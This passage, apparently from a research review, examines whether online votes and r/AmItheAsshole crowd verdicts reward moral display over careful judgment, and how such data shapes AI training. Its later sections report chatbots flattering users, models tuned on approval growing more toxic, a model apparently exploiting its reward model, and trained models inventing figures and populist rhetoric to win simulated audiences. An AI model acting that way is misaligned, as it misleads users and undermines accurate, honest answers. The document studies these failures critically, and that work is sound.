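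This evidence only partly removes the concern that likes favour moral display over careful judgment. A post can fit a user's values without being well reasoned, and a harsh attack on the other party may fit them perfectly. Platform-wide totals of likes and reposts also matched participants' values less well than their own likes and reposts did, and dataset builders usually have the platform-wide totals.

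### Upvotes on Reddit

Reddit supplies much of the vote-labelled text used in training, so evidence from Reddit bears most directly on the question, though it is less dramatic. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) began with 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities in 2020. It compared posts in the top quarter of their community's scores for the month with posts in the bottom half, adjusting for the author's past activity and scores, the community, and the day and hour of posting. The table shows how the odds of a high score changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, and what that change would mean for a post that otherwise had a 25% chance of a high score.

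| Feature | Change in odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prompt for discussion, not a narrow request for help | × 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Easy to read | × 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Causal words, such as "because" | × 1.02 | 25.4% |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | × 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxic language | × 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | × 0.71 | 19.1% |

Two of these results support the worry that votes favour moral display over careful judgment. Words like "perhaps" went with lower scores, and so did questions, though careful judgment often needs such words and may begin with a question about missing facts. Two other results count against the worry, because voters penalized toxicity and slightly favoured words that give reasons. Words for anxiety and sadness went with marginally higher scores, while anger words are not among the significant predictors.

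The penalty for hedging is tiny, and the larger penalty for questions may not apply to comments. A post full of questions is usually a request for help, which most readers can't answer and may scroll past, whereas a comment such as "Had anyone warned him before?" asks for details about the case. Posts and comments may also differ on toxicity. The audit of Reddit Answers described earlier found that voters in advice and support communities slightly favoured toxic comments.

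Together, these features predicted votes only modestly: a model trained on all 100 communities could tell a high-scoring post from a low-scoring one about 65% of the time. Models trained on a single community averaged 73%, and r/AmItheAsshole was among the ten communities where a separate model improved accuracy most. An average over 100 communities may therefore be a poor guide to the few where people argue about right and wrong. *The Language of Approval* also didn't compare votes with human ratings of quality, and it treats a score as a sign of approval, not accuracy.

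For *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) sampled 16,000 comments from the top 5% by score in 80 communities, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They gave GPT-4o each comment and the one it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why the comment earned its upvotes. The model labelled 42% of the comments humorous and 48% relatable. Social commentary, which covers subjects such as corruption and justice, appeared in 43 communities in 2016 and 25 in 2022. Accuracy, critical perspective and respect also appeared in many communities, though less often than humour.

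These figures don't show what made the comments popular. The researchers did not analyse ignored comments in the same way, and jokes may be just as common among those. GPT-4o's labels for voters' reasons were also guesses, and two people who checked a sample found that 77% of the labels fitted the comments.

A separate part of the study compared high-scoring comments with low-scoring ones, rating each for how supportive, agreeable and polite it was. In roughly four-fifths of the communities with a significant result, comments with higher ratings were less likely to score highly. Hostile comments would rate low, but so would jokes and blunt corrections, so this result doesn't establish a preference for hostility. GPT-4o found nothing worth an upvote in only 135 of the 16,000 popular comments, and most of those 135 contained insults or personal attacks. Across Reddit, jokes may therefore outscore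 careful replies more often than denunciations do.

For *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) trained a classifier on r/AmItheAsshole to detect whether a comment blames the person who wrote the post. It was right 89% of the time. They then ran it on the highest-scoring reply to each post from 2018 in ten other communities, most of them for advice or confessions. Posts scored higher when the top reply cleared the poster than when it blamed them.

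This appears to conflict with the Twitter results, since voters rewarded people who had apparently done nothing wrong. But many of these posters were describing how someone else had wronged them. Botzer and colleagues read some of these threads and found that the comments often combined sympathy for the poster with outrage at the other party. The score they measured was for the post, not for these comments. They also suggest that personal stories provoke less of an us-against-them reaction than political news does on Twitter and Facebook.

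The finding suggests that selecting threads by the post's score would favour stories in which the poster is the victim. The resulting dataset would also include replies that condemn someone who never gave their own account. Replies that asked for the other side would belong in the dataset too, but Botzer and colleagues didn't measure how they score.

The paper argues that the moral content of a post must have influenced its score, because people write posts before anyone votes on them. Votes therefore can't have changed the text of a post, but some other feature of the post could still be the cause, such as vivid writing that earns both upvotes and a kind reply. The classifier also gave favourable verdicts to posts with no moral content, which were common in r/CasualConversation.

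### Sincere anger and communities that value expertise

Angry words can be an accurate response to what happened, and a count of moral-emotional words does not show whether an accusation is justified. If the colleague in the expenses example had stolen from a charity and let someone else take the blame, "disgraceful" would be a fair description, and a reply that avoided any judgment would be less careful. Some of the climate tweets that spread well in the 2017 study were about environmental harm, and their authors may have been both upset and right.

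Readers are also poor judges of how angry a writer is, and the motive behind grandstanding is even harder to see. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* reports a study in which people on Twitter rated how outraged they had felt while writing their tweets, and others judged the same tweets. The readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported.

Communities also differ in what they upvote. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* found that in r/2007scape, a forum for players of an online game, "agreement" was among the values of popular comments in 2016, but by 2022 "expertise" and "critical perspective" had replaced it. On r/science in 2016, supportive and polite comments had more than five times the odds of a high score. A popular comment on r/changemyview thanked someone for making the writer think differently about other people's beliefs. Votes in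 such communities may favour careful judgment, and a developer who rejected all votes because of political Twitter would discard them too.

The larger gap in the evidence is that these studies don't measure careful judgment directly. A study can show that condemning language gets more shares without showing that careful language gets fewer, because a comment can contain both. The Twitter and YouTube studies didn't score fairness to the other side, and the closest measures in the Reddit studies are hedging, causal words and politeness. The claim that votes favour display over care is therefore plausible for shares and replies in political disputes, but largely untested for upvotes on moral comments.

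### An audit of a vote filter

A developer can test the claim on the data they intend to use. The audit below is a proposal for doing so.

The first step is to choose threads that contain a moral disagreement, regardless of how popular they became. Within each thread, the test pairs direct replies with similar posting times and positions, using the snapshot method described earlier. The two replies should also take the same side. Otherwise an angry comment might beat a careful one only because the majority agrees with its side.

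Next, people rate the comments without seeing scores, usernames or posting times. One group rates display from 0 to 4, looking for attacks on character, appeals to the audience's side and statements about the writer's own virtue. A different group rates care on the same scale, using the signs of careful judgment listed earlier. Separate groups are better because a rater who has just marked a comment as showy may be reluctant to call it careful. Both groups should include people with different politics, and should rate the text itself, not its author's apparent feelings. Recording whether the facts in the thread support any condemnation would also let researchers analyse justified anger separately.

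Then apply the filter and compare the odds of being kept:

log(odds of being kept) = t + b_D × D + b_C × C

Here D is the display rating, C is the care rating, and t is a constant for each matched pair that accounts for whatever its two comments share. If b_D is 0.2, one more point of display multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If votes favour display over care, b_D should be larger than b_C. If both are positive and equal, voters reward the two qualities equally, and filtering by votes favours neither.

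A simpler version of the test uses pairs in which one comment is clearly higher on display and the other on care. Suppose a developer has 1,000 such pairs. In 700 of them the filter keeps both comments or neither, so those pairs don't show which kind it favours. In 180 it keeps only the display comment, and in 120 only the careful one. The odds ratio is 180/120 = 1.5, with a 95% range of about 1.2 to 1.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

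Strict filters need a different sample because they keep few comments. If only 20 pairs are split, 12 to 8, the odds ratio is again 1.5, but the range is about 0.6 to 3.7. The developer can instead match each of a set of kept comments with a rejected comment from the same thread and compare their ratings. This focuses the raters' time on the comments that matter and still gives a valid odds ratio.

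As a final check, the developer can borrow a test from Burton and colleagues and add the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in each comment to the analysis as if it were a third rating. If this number appears to affect a comment's chance of being kept, something is probably wrong with the matching. Burton and colleagues also reran their analyses with different controls and with the most-shared tweets removed, and found that the result for moral-emotional words could be positive, negative or absent depending on these choices. An audit should also report the results of such variations, not just the most striking one.

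### How a strict cut enlarges a small advantage

A small difference in average score can have a large effect when comments are selected by score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of comments are moral display and 80% are careful judgment, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. Display comments score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. In a random pair with one comment of each kind, the display comment would have the higher score 58% of the time, so it would be labelled as preferred in 58% of such pairs.

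Now set the cut at the median of the careful comments. By definition 50% of them pass, and so do 61.8% of the display comments. The share of display among the comments that pass is

(0.2 × 0.618) / (0.2 × 0.618 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.236

or about 24%. At a cut that only the top 1% of careful comments pass, 2.14% of display comments get through. Both percentages are small, but one is more than twice the other, and display makes up about 35% of what remains. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a much smaller advantage.

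| Careful comments that pass | Display's share, advantage of 0.3 | Display's share, advantage of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 20% | 20% |
| Top 50% | 24% | 21% |
| Top 10% | 29% | 21% |
| Top 1% | 35% | 22% |
| Top 0.1% | 40% | 23% |

The advantage grows as the cutoff rises because a bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step towards its end. A slight shift in the curve only modestly changes the number of comments above a cutoff near the middle, but it can double the number above a cutoff far out, where few comments remain.

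Keeping only the top comment in each thread is also a strict cut. If a thread has 10 display comments and 40 careful ones, with the same advantage of 0.3, the top comment would be a display comment about 32% of the time. The DataComp-LM classifier's good examples included answers chosen this way, though they came from a community for explanations rather than moral argument.

The last column shows that a very small bias has little effect even when magnified. The penalty for tentative words in *The Language of Approval* probably corresponds to an advantage below 0.05 for plainly worded posts, so even a severe cut based on that penalty alone would barely change a dataset. An advantage of 0.3 would require several such preferences combined, or a community with much stronger preferences than average.

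Real scores don't follow a bell curve, since most comments get few votes and a handful get thousands. An audit should therefore count what passes each cut instead of relying on this formula. The spread of scores can matter as much as the average. If display comments had the same average as careful ones but a 20% wider spread, because audiences voted them heavily up or down, they would still make up 20% of the comments that pass a cut at the median, but 40% of those that pass a cut at the careful comments' top 1%. An audit that compared only average scores would find no bias, so it has to compare the two groups at the cut the developer will apply.

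## Turning crowd verdicts into moral labels

On r/AmItheAsshole, readers say who behaved badly in a personal conflict. Researchers turn the readers' comments and votes into a crowd verdict, which they use as a moral label such as "at fault". A developer can train a model to predict these labels or check a chatbot's moral advice against them.

### How a thread gets its verdict

A poster describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. The title begins with "AITA" ("Am I the asshole?") or, if the poster hasn't acted yet, "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole?"). Readers reply with a short code and usually a reason. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) counted the codes in 52,433 judgments on 2,500 posts.

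| Code | Meaning | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | "Not the Asshole": the other party is at fault | 54.4% |
| YTA | "You're the Asshole": the poster is at fault | 29.8% |
| NAH | "No Assholes Here": nobody is at fault | 8.9% |
| ESH | "Everyone Sucks Here": everyone is at fault | 4.8% |
| INFO | The reader needs more information | 2.1% |

Other readers vote on these replies. According to *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024), members may upvote comments they agree with, while downvotes are for spam and off-topic remarks. Upvoting to show agreement is therefore more acceptable here than under Reddit's general etiquette.

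Eighteen hours after the post goes up, a bot finds the highest-scoring comment and makes its code the official verdict. Comments posted later can't change the verdict, however many votes they get. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) gives the delay as 18 days, which is probably a slip.

### Three rules, three verdicts

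Some dataset builders use the official verdict, and others work out their own from the comments. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues used the official verdict for about 97,000 posts, so their labels depend on the top comment. Lourie and colleagues counted how many direct replies gave each verdict and ignored the votes. Betti and colleagues added up the scores of all comments with the same verdict and chose the verdict with the largest total. They discarded posts where that total was below 10.

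In an invented thread with eleven comments, the rules disagree.

| Verdict | Scores of its comments | Highest score | Number of comments | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at fault | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Not at fault | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| At fault | 15, 12, 8, 5 | 15 | 4 | 40 |

The top comment gives "everyone at fault", the comment count gives "not at fault", and the vote total gives "at fault". The top-comment rule disadvantages readers who blame the poster, because they split their votes among four comments. Counting comments avoids that problem but leaves out everyone who voted without writing. Adding up votes includes those people, but it may count one reader four times if they upvoted all four "at fault" comments. It also favours the side whose comments more people saw.

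Some of the disagreement disappears when researchers reduce the codes to two. Betti and colleagues treated "everyone at fault" as blaming the poster and "nobody at fault" as clearing the poster. In the invented thread, the top comment then blames the poster, and so do the votes, by 60 to 24. The number of comments still favors the poster, by six to five. Merging the codes also removes the distinction between "you were both wrong" and "you were wrong".

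A label that depends on a single comment is also hard to predict from the story. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the official verdict from the post, and it was right 62% of the time. Always guessing that the poster was not at fault would have been right about 75% of the time. A similar classifier was right 86% of the time when predicting whether a commenter blamed the poster from the comment's text, with the verdict code removed. Noisy labels are one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the post classifier cut off long posts.

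### What a single label loses

The main part of Scruples contains 32,766 posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 judgments. Posters often edit their stories after reading the replies, so Lourie and colleagues recovered the original text from copies that a bot had saved. They used only direct replies to the post, which they expected to be more relevant and more independent. A program searched each reply for a verdict code. They checked 625 comments by hand and found that the program had detected 94% of the "not at fault" verdicts but only 78% of the requests for more information, so the dataset somewhat understates how often readers made such requests.

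In one example from Scruples, the poster said "Sorry, not interested" to a door-to-door salesperson and closed the door. All seven judgments cleared the poster, so the dataset labels the salesperson as in the wrong. The commenters could have chosen "nobody at fault", but some may have meant only that the poster had done nothing bad.

Scruples keeps the number of judgments for each verdict, so a model can learn to predict how people divided. Lourie and colleagues wanted the model to distinguish two meanings of "50%". It might be confident that half the community would blame the poster, or it might expect near-unanimity without knowing which way. Their model therefore gives each verdict j a positive number α_j, and the share of people it expects to choose that verdict is

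α_j / (sum of all the α values)

With two verdicts, α values of 50 and 50 predict an even split with high confidence. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 also give each verdict an expected share of 50%, but they predict that nearly everyone will agree, with either verdict equally likely. A model could not learn this difference from a dataset that stored only the winning verdict.

Even the full counts can be rough estimates of a community's opinion. The median post in Scruples has eight judgments. If five of eight commenters clear the poster, and they are a random sample of the community, the share of the whole community that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 86%.

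Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested how well language models reproduce such divisions. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 comments. Because models may have seen the forum in training, they used a language model to rewrite each post without the forum's jargon. They kept only the posts that the same model failed to identify as coming from r/AmItheAsshole in all three attempts. That left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, each either "acceptable" (NTA) or "unacceptable" (YTA).

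They asked each model for as many judgments per dilemma as people had given, then compared the percentage of "acceptable" judgments from the model and from people. On average, the GPT models differed from people by 25 percentage points and the Claude models by 28. A panel of several models did slightly better, at 22. The models came close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time they were asked, usually "acceptable".

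Part of this increase is arithmetic. If 95% of people call something acceptable and a model always does, the gap is 5 points. If only 55% of people do, the gap is 45 points, even though the model still agrees with the majority. A model that learned single labels perfectly would show this pattern. The models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

A single label also leaves out people's reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models cited into 60 types, and the ten most common accounted for 35% of mentions by people and 82% by models. When they gave models samples of the values people had cited on similar topics, the panel's gap on the most divided dilemmas fell from 31 points to 5. A developer who keeps only the verdict therefore discards information about disagreement that the comments contain.

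### Delphi and the average moral opinion

Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, outputs a moral judgment on almost any short description. In examples from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), it labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad.

Delphi took some of its situations from the forum, but its moral judgments came mainly from paid workers rather than the forum's votes. About 87% of its roughly 1.67 million training examples come from Social Chemistry, a dataset in which paid workers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations. Some of those situations came from r/AmItheAsshole, and others from a confessions forum, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Fewer than 2% of the examples came from Scruples, and these were from a separate part of it called Dilemmas, where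 five paid workers chose the less ethical of two actions taken from post titles. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe the workers as mainly educated, white and based in the US.

On new examples, Delphi matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. This measures agreement with the kind of people who labelled the training data, and a model with a high score can still make terrible mistakes. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judged genocide "okay" if it created jobs.

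Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to turning crowd verdicts into moral labels at all. They recall Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was very close to the truth. They argue that anyone can check an ox's weight, but morality has no single answer that people can verify in the same way. The average moral opinion may just be the majority's prejudice, and their example is hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe.

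They also argue that a model that outputs moral judgments tells people how to behave, even if its developers intend only to describe opinion. Societies revise their morals through debate, but people can't debate with Delphi or hold anyone clearly responsible for its answers. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, add that such a model can at best imitate one population at one time.

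In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that describing moral opinion doesn't mean endorsing it. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in many countries believe without endorsing those beliefs. They also reject the claim that contradictory judgments make a poor starting point. Philosophers who follow John Rawls begin with conflicting intuitions and adjust both the intuitions and their general principles until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium.

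Jiang and colleagues note that people who believe in objective moral truths could expect the average of many judgments to approach those truths, as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar, but they take no side themselves. Averaging works when people's mistakes point in different directions and cancel out, but a shared prejudice remains in the average. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowd judgments carry such prejudices and must be corrected using principles of justice. They retrained their model, Delphi, with workers' corrections to its answers on 78,131 questions from the public, many about race, gender and other identities. Its error rate on a test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights fell from 1.30% to 0.68%. They also say that nobody should use Delphi for moral advice.

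The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey reports what percentage of a specified population disapproves, whereas Delphi outputs "It's wrong". The appeal to Rawls concerns what philosophers could do with the judgments later, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve contradictions that way. A dataset builder can avoid much of the problem by storing a label such as "62% of 40 commenters on this forum blamed the poster", which remains true even if the commenters were wrong.

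### Bias in the verdicts

Among 33,421 posts whose authors gave their age and gender, Betti and colleagues found that men had 2.2 times women's odds of receiving a blaming verdict. The forum may judge men more harshly, or men may post about worse behaviour. To separate these explanations, the researchers used language models to match men's posts with women's posts that told similar stories. The posts in each pair also had to share a topic, and their authors had to be no more than five years apart in age.

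With strict matching, Betti and colleagues found no significant difference in how often men and women were blamed. Looser matching produced 699 pairs, and in these men were 6 percentage points more likely to be blamed. The researchers then had people read 100 of the looser pairs. The difference was 3 points, which was not significant, in pairs the readers found similar, and 30 points in the rest. They conclude that poor matches explain the remaining gap.

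The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For the similar pairs, the 95% range runs from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them, so a moderate bias in either direction is still possible. Even the looser matching covered only 6% of men's posts. With that matching, men also received more blame in stories about friendship and relationships, but not in stories about family.

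In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) studied 126,716 comments by people who had mentioned their age and gender in other posts. After adjusting for factors such as topic and each gender's general leniency, they found that commenters were 3.2 points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. The difference was 5.4 points when the poster's opponent was of the other gender, and it disappeared when both parties were of the same gender. Commenters also slightly favoured posters close to their own age.

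These results are compatible with those of Betti and colleagues. Women wrote 81% of the comments in the 2026 study. If men and women favour their own gender equally, the make-up of the jury would give a female poster an advantage of about

3.2 × (0.81 − 0.19) = 2.0 points

The matching study was too imprecise to detect such a small difference. A 2-point advantage would change a label based on comment counts only when opinion was almost evenly divided, which is another reason to keep the counts. Its effect on labels based on votes is unknown because Reddit doesn't reveal who voted.

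### One side of the story

The other person in the conflict rarely gets to reply. If the woman in the expenses example posted on r/AmItheAsshole, readers would probably not hear from her colleague, who might have said that their manager had approved his claims. A verdict of "not at fault" would therefore be a judgment on her account, and it could be reasonable even if the account was wrong.

Like someone posting on the forum, a user who describes a quarrel to a chatbot gives only one side. A careful adviser would often ask a question first, but only about 2% of the judgments in Scruples were requests for more information. Researchers also tend to remove such requests. Hou and colleagues left out comments that asked for more information, and Russo and colleagues kept only the two codes for "at fault" and "not at fault". A model trained on the remaining verdicts would learn to judge absent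 people without seeing a case in which the best response was to ask for more facts.

Posters also choose which conflicts to share. Betti and colleagues note that members discuss how often people come to the forum for validation, and posts whose writers are judged not at fault tend to score higher, as Botzer and colleagues found on other advice forums. The readers are self-selected too. Betti and colleagues describe them as mostly young, female and American, and Russo and colleagues add that they are comfortable discussing personal matters online. Having more than 22 million subscribers doesn't make the forum representative, and a small number of very active members write a large share of the comments. Reading other people's verdicts first may also change a reader's own, as in the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues.

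### Verdicts as a test for flattery

Despite these faults, the forum's verdicts have an advantage over a chatbot's thumbs-up button. A user who describes a quarrel and then rates the chatbot's answer is rating a judgment of their own behavior. On r/AmItheAsshole, strangers decide, and they often tell posters what they don't want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues have used the forum's verdicts as a human standard in testing chatbots for "social sycophancy", or excessive flattery of the user, and found the chatbots too flattering by that standard. This is good evidence against rejecting votes altogether, because the crowd's verdicts revealed a fault that users' own approval would hide.

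The basic test compares a forum's verdict on a post with a chatbot's response to the same story. If the forum blamed the poster and the chatbot takes the poster's side, the chatbot was more lenient. How much this proves depends on how strongly the commenters agreed. Suppose a test uses 100 posts, and in each of them 60% of commenters blamed the poster. Every post is labeled "at fault", so a chatbot that clears 40 posters looks very lenient, but commenters picked at random, one from each thread, would also clear about 40. If 95% of commenters had blamed the poster each time, the random commenters would clear only about five, and the chatbot's 40 would be much stronger evidence of leniency.

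Leniency can also have causes other than flattery. Russo and colleagues told their models to act as impartial evaluators of "the main actor", and the models still leaned towards "acceptable" in divided cases. To isolate flattery, a tester can present the same conflict as the user's own and as a stranger's, or tell it once from each side, and check whether the chatbot clears whoever is asking. The test also needs posts where the forum cleared the poster, because a chatbot that blamed everyone would get a perfect score on posts where the forum blamed the poster.

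A crowd willing to blame people isn't necessarily careful. Voters on the forum have little reason to please the poster, but commenters may be trying to please the voters. Among the comments Hou and colleagues studied, a language model rated those that blamed the poster as less warm and less understanding of the poster's experience. A colder tone may be fair if the poster behaved badly, but it doesn't show that the commenter weighed the facts.

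The verdict code doesn't record this difference either. Both replies about the padded expenses could carry the code "not at fault", although one denounces the colleague and the other asks whether anyone had warned him. The angry reply, which outscored the other 20 to 9, would also set the official verdict. A developer who wants to detect flattery can use near-unanimous verdicts as the standard without training the chatbot on the comments that produced them.

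## Training and tuning models on approval

A developer can reward a model for pleasing users or for pleasing onlookers, such as the voters on r/AmItheAsshole, but the two audiences may encourage different faults. Users rating answers to their own questions may reward flattery, because the answers are partly about them. Onlookers have less reason to care how the user feels, but they may reward moral display, such as a scathing line about someone they already dislike.

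In the expenses example, both the woman and onlookers might like the angry reply, since it takes her side and lets readers despise a thief. Suppose instead that she had reported her colleague out of spite, knowing that their manager had approved his claims. Onlookers might then prefer a reply that calls her a disgrace, while she might prefer one that says she did the right thing. Conflicts in which the user is at fault are therefore the best test of whose approval has shaped a model.

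### Six models tuned on Reddit karma

Scott and Roberts used onlookers' approval to train a reward model with 1 billion parameters. They took about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 communities from a Reddit archive. The model learned to predict whether a comment would be rewarding, defined as reaching 40% of its parent comment's score. Its input included the post, the parent comment and some of the other replies, but not the community's name, the time or the author. It labelled 70.8% of new comments correctly.

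The 40% rule works badly at low scores. If a parent has a score of 2, a reply that nobody has voted on keeps its starting score of 1, which is 50% of the parent's score, so it counts as rewarding. A reply with a score of 300 doesn't count if its parent has a score of 1,000, because it reaches only 30%. The reward model may therefore have partly learned to recognise threads where few people vote.

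Scott and Roberts then used reinforcement learning, with this reward model scoring the replies, to tune six language models from the Falcon, LLaMA and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They tuned one version of each on ordinary chatbot conversations and another on Reddit threads. The chat-tuned versions saw no Reddit text during tuning, so Reddit's voters could influence them only through the reward, whereas the models in the "Brain Rot" experiment had learned to imitate popular tweets.

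The table gives two of the results. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a score closer to zero is better. A lower toxicity score is better.

| Model | Toxicity before | After chats | After Reddit | TruthfulQA before | After chats | After Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
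| LLaMA 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Tuning on ordinary chats made five of the six models less toxic and left LLaMA almost unchanged. Tuning on Reddit made the Falcon and LLaMA models more toxic but all three Pythia models less toxic. The two smallest Pythia models were less toxic after tuning on Reddit than after tuning on chats.

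TruthfulQA scores fell for all six models tuned on chats but rose for the three Pythia models tuned on Reddit, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that factuality is "consistently diminished" in all conditions. The rises are hard to interpret because Pythia 70M and Pythia 1B finished with almost identical scores (−5.435 and −5.436), although the 1B model is about 14 times the size of the other. Both may have drifted into the same narrow style of writing, which seems more likely than their becoming equally truthful.

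Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves create the conflict between pleasing readers and being accurate, since truthfulness fell even in models tuned only on ordinary chats. They also found that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, so the models had probably not just forgotten facts. But Scott and Roberts didn't tune the same models on the same chats with a different reward, so some of the drop in truthfulness could come from the tuning process rather than from Reddit's voters.

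Every model improved slightly at recognising humour, which Scott and Roberts tested as a sign that a model can "read the room". Scores rose by at most 0.016 after training on chats and 0.029 after training on Reddit. The highest score was 0.535, while guessing would score about 0.5 on a two-way test with equal numbers of jokes and other texts.

The results for flattery depended on the model family. Scott and Roberts used a test that measures how far a model affirms a user's beliefs whether or not they are right. Falcon 1B's score fell from 0.482 to 0.383 after tuning on chats and 0.182 after tuning on Reddit, and Falcon 7B followed the same pattern. LLaMA's score rose from 0.998 to 1.011 and 1.103, respectively, while the Pythia models stayed close to zero. The paper's conclusion lists flattery among the things that tuning on chats reliably reduces, but its own analysis found no significant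 overall effect. LLaMA may be a special case, because the reward model came from the same family and may have been easier for it to exploit.

None of the tests involved judging a conflict. The training votes came from thousands of communities, most of which probably had little to do with morality, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tuned model would answer the woman's question more like the angry commenter or the careful one.

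### Better predictions, worse models

Scott and Roberts also trained a reward model that took each comment's community and posting time as input. It predicted karma better, ranking a rewarding comment above an unrewarding one 77% of the time instead of 75%. But the models tuned with it were worse on several measures. Falcon 1B's toxicity score rose to 0.100, compared with 0.041 under the original reward model and 0.058 before any tuning. Its flattery score rose to 0.593, and its humour score fell below its level before tuning.

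The likely reason is that the reward model can rely on the community and the time instead of the words. In some forums, or at some hours, a comment may be likely to reach the 40% mark whatever its author writes. With this information, the model can make better predictions while learning less from the words. But a chatbot can change only the words of its reply, and the model may now score those less accurately. The extra data helps to predict exposure, meaning how many people will see a comment, rather than approval, so it doesn't help a chatbot write a better reply.

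Scott and Roberts didn't test this explanation directly, and they tried the second reward model on only two language models. The other, Pythia 1B, scored slightly lower on humour but had its best scores yet for flattery and toxicity. Its toxicity score of −0.018 may be an error, however, because no other toxicity score in the paper is below zero.

Developers should choose a reward model by testing the models trained with it. Its accuracy at predicting votes is a poor substitute, because some predictors of votes have nothing to do with the text.

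### Simulated voters and followers

Scott and Roberts collected votes that Reddit users had already cast, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had a simulated audience react to each new message. They had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

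For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who each chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each character thought of the messages.

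The trained models won more than half of their contests against their original versions. With text feedback, Qwen won 53.0% of election contests and 57.5% of social media contests, while Llama won 54.9% and 52.4%. In sales, Qwen hardly improved (50.5%) but Llama won 55.9%.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

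| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

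Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 29%. The 188.6% rise in disinformation cited in the abstract is Qwen's increase on the same measure, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

"Disinformation" here means only that a message contained numbers missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. A false accusation without a number would not count. The simulated followers saw the posts but not the article, so they could not notice a changed figure, and a more precise or dramatic one could only help a post win their approval.

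The abstract also pairs some gains and harms that came from different models or training methods. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain came from Llama, while both increases came from Qwen trained with a different method. The Llama model with that gain produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The abstract's sales figures are both for Llama but come from different training methods.

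Populist rhetoric is the closest thing in this experiment to moral display. The check for it looked for charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which encourage readers to side with decent people against an enemy. In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and the trained versions added that the "radical progressive left" was attacking the Constitution.

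This result also held up best when El and Zou replaced the characters with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language then rose by 19.3% on average, compared with 9.8% for the first audience. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

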